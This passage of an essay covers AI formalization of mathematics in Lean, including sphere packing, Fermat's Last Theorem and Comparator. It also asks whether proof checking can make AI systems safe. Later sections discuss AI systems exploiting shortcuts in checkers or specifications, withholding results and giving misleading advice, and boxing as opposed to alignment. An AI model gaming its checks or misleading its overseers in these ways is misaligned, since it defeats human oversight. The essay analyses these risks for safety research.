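Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional theorem, by Viazovska and four collaborators, in two weeks. This time it had no blueprint for the proof, though it could build on the finished eight-dimensional code. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* says that Gauss received only the original paper and searched the literature itself when necessary.

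Reports of the project give very different line counts because they count different things:

| Lines of Lean | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | Dimension 8, before Gauss took over |
| 80,000 | Dimension 8, after Gauss's five days |
| 60,000 | Dimension 8, after compression |
| about 120,000 | Dimension 24 alone |
| about 200,000 | Both dimensions, as released |
| 500,000 | The project at its peak, before clean-up |

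Some accounts confuse the work on dimensions 8 and 24. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) attributes the 200,000 lines of code to dimension 24 alone. Dahme, an investor in the company, writes that Gauss formalized the proofs for both dimensions with "no humans in the loop", which leaves out two years of human preparation for dimension 8.

The human team had not expected this. Math, Inc. had contributed some smaller proofs in November 2025 and then stopped communicating. "It was our project," Hariharan said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, adding that part of it was meant to be a student's thesis. Poiroux replied that the company had been too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, and had run the eight-dimensional proof as a test. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider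 the consequences," Poiroux said, and promised to be more careful.

Jeremy Avigad, who directs a US institute for computer-aided mathematics, is more critical in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026). He writes that Math, Inc. chose to work in secret, and borrows Matt Ballard's phrase "drive-by proving". One worry was credit, since most of the team were early in their careers. A bigger one was that Math, Inc. would declare the project finished. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the team wanted to understand the proof better and build a library that others could use. Math, Inc. did work with the team on the wording of its announcements and promised to help improve the code.

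Gauss's code needed cleaning up. Hariharan and colleagues found proofs hundreds of lines long beside separate proofs of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, and many small definitions that a person would not have bothered with. Compressing the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 had been harder than generating the proof. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team eventually gave up on the clean-up, threw the code away and started again with help from other AI.

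The kernel checks ugly code as reliably as clean code, so ugly code doesn't weaken Han's claim about safety. It is more of a problem for the plan to train models on a growing library. A model might still learn something from clumsy proofs, but Math, Inc. has not published an experiment that measures how much.

### What is known about how Gauss works

Math, Inc. has said little about how Gauss works. Someone who attended Lichtman and Han's MIT talk found it "very light on technical details". Poiroux said that, for the prime number theorem, Gauss started mainly from statements that depended on no others and worked up towards the final theorem. Gauss's agents run in parallel on Infinibranch. Forum participants could not establish whether the company had trained its own model or organised existing models into a large system of agents, although Poiroux said it had not trained Gauss on Kontorovich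 and Tao's project.

Math, Inc. has also released an open tool, *Open Gauss*. A user can type `/autoformalize` to start an agent on a Lean project, and can monitor several agents at once. The tool handles setup, sessions and recovery from failures. The instructions for proving and formalizing come from a separate package by Cameron Freer of Math, Inc., and the agents run on Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Because Open Gauss organises other companies' models, it doesn't show what runs inside the Gauss that formalized sphere packing.

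### Fermat's Last Theorem

Other groups soon had a method that worked, whether or not it was the same as Gauss's. In May 2026 researchers at Meta released Atlas, a Lean library that their agents had translated from 26 textbooks. *AutoformBot* (2026) reports that it contains 45,000 declarations and 500,000 lines. On 4 September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and relies on a great deal of modern number theory. Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalize part of the argument.

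Dozens of Claude agents formalized the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August, in 13 million lines. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* credits the success to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. It stores every statement in a graph like a blueprint's, except that the agents wrote this one themselves. Each agent can use the graph to see what to prove next and look up what others have proved. The agents also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones.

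People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents could also draw on earlier human work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* acknowledges 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and one other. Two independent checkers accepted the proof, and one also confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The model was general-purpose, not a specialised prover.

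A year earlier, Rute had asked Buzzard how he would feel if Math, Inc. formalized Fermat's Last Theorem first, and Buzzard had answered, "I would be elated!" He welcomed Anthropic's result and observed that such code was now "robust enough to be built upon", because the proof had many layers. Outsiders will find the code much harder to build on. The agents proved many deep theorems only in the special cases that Fermat required. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) reports that compiling the proof takes about five and a half hours on a 96-core machine, and one of the checkers needs another 15 hours. Buzzard is continuing with his own formalization of a more modern proof.

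By October an individual mathematician could do this kind of work. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes how he and his collaborators formalized several major results on fluid equations and a 145-page paper of his own, each in about two days or less.

### Formalizing everything

On 8 September 2026, four days after the Fermat announcement, Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. He estimates that this would take about 10 billion lines, some 4,000 times the size of Mathlib, and compares it to the Human Genome Project. Han has similar hopes, and in an IEEE Spectrum article that Hales quotes, he sees the start of a transformation "where extremely large-scale formalizations are commonplace".

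There is a good economic case for one shared library, because each group currently formalizes background mathematics separately and in incompatible forms. Asher, who supports the project, points to OpenAI's counterexample in the unit-distance problem. A formalization that assumed two results from class field theory needed about 33,000 lines, while one that proved everything needed 1.2 million.

In October, Avigad, Buzzard and five other experienced formalizers replied to calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They share the goal but object to the hurry. They argue that when a theorem is not in doubt, a formal proof is valuable only if people use it, and they expect little further use for either Gauss's sphere-packing code or the Fermat proof. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all," because a huge library that nobody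 uses would waste millions of dollars and could discourage anyone from building a good one.

OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that becomes infinite in finite time. The written proof was mostly incomprehensible, but there is little doubt that the result is correct because a Lean proof came with it. This is close to the situation Han had in mind, in which a machine produces an argument that people cannot follow and a kernel verifies it. Avigad and colleagues hope for AI systems that write formal proofs as they work and discard whatever Lean rejects, which for mathematics is nearly Han's verified superintelligence. Anthropic says that Claude already seems to use partial Lean proofs in this way when it looks for new results.

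The disagreement is therefore about the library. Lichtman's supporters also want each concept defined once and each result reused everywhere, but the sphere-packing and Fermat projects did not produce code like that. Someone has to decide which definitions the rest of mathematics should build on, and people have little reason to spend time on that decision when a project measures progress by lines of code.

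### Beyond mathematics

Han's wider argument depends on the same method working on software, where Math, Inc. has published much less. Its closest result concerns FRI, a cryptographic protocol that lets one computer convince another that a large table of data has the right algebraic form, without the second computer reading all of it. Gauss formalized a security proof in about 2,000 lines, again from a blueprint with human scaffolding. The final theorem in Math, Inc.'s *Certifying the FRI protocol* puts the chance that a cheat goes undetected below 2⁻⁷⁹ for a particular choice of parameters. This is useful, but the theorem is about the protocol as a mathematical object, so a program that implements FRI could still contain a bug.

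*Autoformalization is Required for Sovereignty* (Chitra, Han and Lichtman, 2026), an essay written with one of the company's investors, argues that checking a proof and checking a program are "the same skill". This is literally true in Lean, where a proof is a kind of program and the kernel checks both in the same way. But most important software is not written in Lean. To verify a C program, someone must first describe in Lean what C code does when it runs, including how it uses memory, and then state what the program should do. The essay calls specification "the real bottleneck".

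Math, Inc. is now attempting this with the software company Galois, in a project that a centre at the research organisation RAND conceived and funds. The companies are trying to verify about 1,200 lines of C in the Linux kernel that carry out the handshake for WireGuard, a widely used system for private network connections. In the handshake, two computers establish the keys that encrypt their traffic. Galois is working in Rocq, an older proof assistant with mature tools for C, while Math, Inc. is attempting the same proof in Lean, where the tools are newer. Galois' *High Voltage* promises either a proof that the code follows its specification and uses memory safely, or a detailed account of what prevented one. Neither company appears to have announced a result, and Math, Inc. does not seem to have published any other verified software that people run. WireGuard is also a favourable case,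 because the code is short and the protocol already has a precise specification.

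## What a checked proof guarantees about an AI system

If the WireGuard project succeeds, a proof assistant will have accepted a theorem about 1,200 lines of C. The theorem is only as reliable as the program that checked it. It helps people who use the network only if it means what the people who wrote it intended and covers what users need. An AI system adds a further difficulty, because it may do much more than produce the outputs that somebody checks.

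### The checker

Lean's kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In late July 2026, a user reported a soundness bug, an error that can let the kernel accept a false theorem, and the developers had a fix ready an hour later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

A fault in Lean's logic would be more serious than a fault in the program. Hales considers this risk in his October 2026 assessment of Lean's reliability. Lean uses type theory where most mathematicians use set theory, and Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate each into the other. Translating type theory into set theory requires ZFC plus extra axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean can prove a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers if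 and only if ZFC can prove it with infinitely many of these sets. Claims about what a program does on every possible input amount to statements of this kind. Someone who accepts Lean's logic for software therefore relies on axioms that set theorists have studied for generations without finding a contradiction.

Programming mistakes are more likely, and the usual reply is that anyone can recheck the proof with a different program. This became much easier in October 2026. AI agents had become very good at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel, and de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four additional kernels and a command that runs a project through all of them.

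One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the nonprofit that develops Lean. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of a contradiction, because a contradiction holds in no model. Flypitch relied on the same principle. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, which assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. Some such assumption has to remain, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two languages' compilers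 are very unlikely to have the same bug.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a more philosophical objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because Friedman does not *know* that a theorem is true before studying the proof. The same applies to most readers, who will never run a kernel or read its source code. They still have to trust the kernel, so Morph's word "trustless" is an exaggeration. But the kernel is a small program that experts can read and rewrite, and trusting it is much safer than trusting a neural network that nobody fully understands.

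### The statement

A sound kernel can still accept the wrong theorem. Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include zero. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed and would accept a proof of its negation, which a careless reader might mistake for a refutation of Fermat. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

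This error would surface when someone tried and failed to prove the theorem. Errors that make a theorem too easy to prove are worse, because the proof succeeds and doesn't reveal them. Zhang (2026), in *Sage*, finds that machine translations that compile may drop assumptions, change numerical bounds, or be true only because their assumptions can't be met.

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about AI-written Lean: whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* is the source for the last two, which it paraphrases.

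Answering the first question can take a lot of reading. By November 2026 the company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that Han's team had tried to state, without proof, in Formal Abstracts. The file with Axiom's statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that belong to no infinite family. He thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against errors like the one in the Fermat example, since a wrong definition of a group would probably make the classification false. It is weaker evidence against errors that make a theorem easier to prove.

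A paper can come with Lean code that does not prove its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026, with Lean code for about 290 of the results, but in around 38 of these cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture. Buzzard adds that nobody had yet asked all four questions about many of the other results, though he had no reason to expect failures. Three papers from the release, none of which had Lean code, have been retracted because of a sign error.

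Even compiling the code can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory, and he could say nothing about the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 500 gigabytes of RAM. In principle anyone can check a proof independently, but checking the largest ones requires equipment that few individuals own.

Artificial Wasteland, a website that backs its claims with 26 Lean files, applied Buzzard's questions to its own work. Six kernels each accepted all 26 files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen English statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

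Comparator, a tool for judging Lean proofs, automates much of the checking. Someone first writes a challenge, a Lean file that contains the definitions and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. An AI system or another person then submits a solution. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports the proof for checking outside it. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a pass establishes three facts:

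- The theorem in the solution matches the one in the challenge exactly, including every definition it depends on.
- Every kernel that the user has selected accepts the proof.
- The proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.

Lean's developers recommend Comparator for any proof whose source might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. This is close to what Han needs, which is a procedure that doesn't depend on the prover's honesty, but it still depends on the challenge being right.

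Math, Inc. relies on Comparator in *FormalQualBench*, a collection of theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Each problem is a small file with the necessary definitions and one theorem to prove. The company's instructions permit only Lean's three standard axioms, but their sample settings leave an additional kernel, nanoda, switched off. The statements are fixed in advance, so a high score shows that a system can prove them but not that it can faithfully translate mathematics into Lean.

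The plan to formalize all of mathematics is most vulnerable to errors in translation, since nobody could write a challenge for every theorem in the literature. Ganesh (2026), in *AIProver*, tested systems on 771 theorems and proofs that had no public Lean version. Given four attempts, Claude Code produced a translation with the right meaning 41.9% of the time, and 79.8% with AIProver's help. Zhang reports 87.4% for Sage, also with four attempts, on 175 olympiad problems, compared with 19.4% for an earlier system. These are large gains, but a library with even a tenth of its statements wrong would be a poor foundation for other work.

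Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the trouble is fundamental. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so a system could still translate most actual papers well. They also find that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that has to make the code compile may repair or replace a faulty step. If the Lean theorem is stated correctly, it is still true, whatever is wrong with the written argument. But people who hope to learn from the written proof cannot rely on it just because Lean has checked a different one.

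### The specification of a real task

A mathematician who asks for a proof of a theorem has at least written down what they want, unlike most people who give an AI agent a job.

In a small example from Han's 2025 talk, the task was to start a server on port 8000, a numbered channel through which other programs can reach it. Han prepared a virtual machine and gave copies to several agents, which raced to satisfy the same "verification condition". One agent failed and another succeeded, and its machine could go straight into the next stage of the work.

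The simplest condition for this task is that port 8000 accepts a connection. A server could pass this test even if it returned blank pages, sent the owner's private files to every visitor, or crashed after the first visit. Replacing the test with a proof that the port *always* accepts connections would rule out the crash, but not the blank pages or the leaked files.

A better specification would describe the correct response to each request and list who may see which files. All of this concerns data inside a computer, so an engineer with enough patience could write it in Lean, but might still leave something out. lean-zip is a file-compression program that AI agents proved correct in Lean. The podcast episode *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) describes a test in which Claude looked for inputs that would make lean-zip fail. After 105 million runs, Claude had found two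 bugs, both in parts of the program that users run but the proof did not cover.

"Safe" and "harmless" are much harder to specify. Suppose the server answers medical questions from the public, and its owner wants a proof that every answer is harmless. The same sentence about a dose could help one reader and injure another, so a formal definition would have to account for people's bodies, what they already know, and what they are likely to do with the answer. It would also have to specify how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit, and people disagree about that.

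The owner could substitute something easier to define, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a score from another neural network. Lean could then establish that every answer avoids the phrases or scores well, but the theorem would cover only the list or the score. A capable system searching for high-scoring answers would find ones whose scores are too high, much as Han's chess agents could find moves that the engine overrates.

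The essay *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues for using formal methods to oversee AI systems whose arguments exceed human ability, but it raises a possible limit: "Knowing what a human actually wants may be inseparable from being one." Its author admits to not knowing whether this is true, and the concern may be too pessimistic. An AI system could propose a specification, show people examples of what it would allow, and let them correct it. But people would still have to recognise the bad examples.

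A more modest answer is to specify particular harms. An engineer can state precisely that a program never writes outside its own folder, or never spends more than a set amount, and a proof of either would be useful. Many such rules together might make an agent considerably safer, but proving that it follows them would not prove that it is harmless.

### The system's aims and actions

Even if all the specifications were right, critics of Morph's "trustless alignment" would still object that checking outputs is containment, or "boxing", and not alignment. Boxing means screening whatever passes from an AI system to the outside. An aligned system would not need this screening, because it would be trying to do what people intend.

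For a system that only proves theorems, the distinction hardly matters, because a theorem is true whatever the motives of its prover. It matters more as the system's work broadens. A system with bad aims could choose which results to prove or withhold, and it could surround a valid proof with misleading advice in English. If an agent has access to email or a bank account, checking its code or mathematics does not cover what it does with that access. Alignment, if anyone could achieve it, would help in all these cases and in ones nobody had thought of.

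The best reply is that checking a proof does not get harder as the prover gets cleverer. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and says that a proof checker can be written in 300 lines of Python. An expert who reviews an argument in English has no such protection, because a cleverer author can write a more convincing wrong argument. *Asking the Right Question* likewise concludes from OpenAI's unit-distance counterexample that expert review alone will not keep up. The reply also does not depend on solving alignment, for which nobody has a reliable method.

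This guarantee needs two qualifications. First, checking time depends on the length of a proof, and AI systems write very long ones. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura warns that current methods for checking with external kernels do not scale to libraries of a billion lines or more. This is probably a solvable engineering problem. Second, and more fundamentally, a more capable prover cannot get a correct kernel to accept a bad proof, but it will be better at finding any mistakes that remain in the kernel and the specification. De Moura (2026) writes in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that "Reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut." Verifying the kernel is a good way to address mistakes in the checker, but specifications cannot be verified in the same way, because the highest authority to check them against is what people want.

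### Guarantees about the physical world

Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme that tries to cover an AI system's actions as well as its outputs. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Szegedy, set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate may be an outright proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

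Consider an AI system that controls the drain of a 10-litre tank. The world model says that between 0 and 2 litres flow in each minute, and that an open drain removes 3. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The controller opens the drain for a minute whenever it finds 7 litres or more. If x is the level now and x′ the level a minute later, then

- when x is below 7, x′ is at most x + 2, which is below 9;
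- when x is at least 7 and below 9, x′ is at most x + 2 − 3, which is below 8.

A tank that starts below 9 litres therefore always stays below 9. Lean could check this easily, and the argument would work just as well if a neural network had designed the controller. But if a pipe bursts and 4 litres a minute flow in, the level rises by a litre a minute even with the drain open, and the tank overflows. The theorem is still true, but the world model was wrong about the inflow.

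Han's proposal includes a verifier and a specification, but Han and his companies have said little about a world model. Unlike mathematics, science and AI systems that act in the world need one. The last step of Han's argument therefore depends on the hardest part of guaranteed safe AI, and he doesn't explain how to do it.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can do it soon. The tank is simple, but the dangers that worry people most, such as an AI system helping to make a biological weapon, involve cells, human bodies and whole societies, for which science has no complete set of rules. Even with good rules, anyone writing a proof would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson also points out that someone who receives a proof about a machine in another country can check the proof, but has to send an inspector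 to find out whether the machine matches it.

Supporters can answer that engineers have never needed a complete description of the world, because they use cautious bounds. The tank's designer could assume an inflow of up to 5 litres, fit a bigger drain, and add a sensor that shuts off the supply if the inflow exceeds that. The proof then depends on a much weaker assumption about the pipe. This is a good answer for tanks, bridges and perhaps power grids, where engineers know what can go wrong and roughly how badly. It is much less convincing for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because nobody knows what a cautious bound on its influence would be.

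Dickson also expected advances in AI to come too late to help much. The formalizations of 2026 are evidence against this for writing proofs. Agents might now take weeks to write a large proof about a power grid that would once have taken people years. But none of the 2026 formalizations required finding out how anything in the physical world behaves, and writing proofs faster does not fill the gaps in our knowledge of biology.

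Tegmark avoids much of the difficulty by proposing that people deploy programs written by the most powerful neural networks, rather than the networks themselves. People would write a specification, and the network would produce an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets it. A small checker would verify the proof before anyone used the program. Tegmark calls this "vericoding". The network could have any aims, since it would never control anything. In tests he reported in November 2025, AI systems succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When people supplied the code and the AI system only had to prove it correct, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. His group was also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

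This is close to what Han proposes for software, but it answers the objection about boxing more clearly, because the dangerous system stays in the box and a simpler one comes out. The approach works only for skills that a network can export as a program. Tegmark conjectures that the exportable share grows with intelligence, because cats can't write down anything they know and people can write down some of it. Exporting a skill is plausible for steering a rocket, one of his examples, where the goal is clear and the physics is well understood. It is harder to imagine for an assistant that gives medical advice, because its skill lies largely in understanding what people mean, and nobody has a specification for that.
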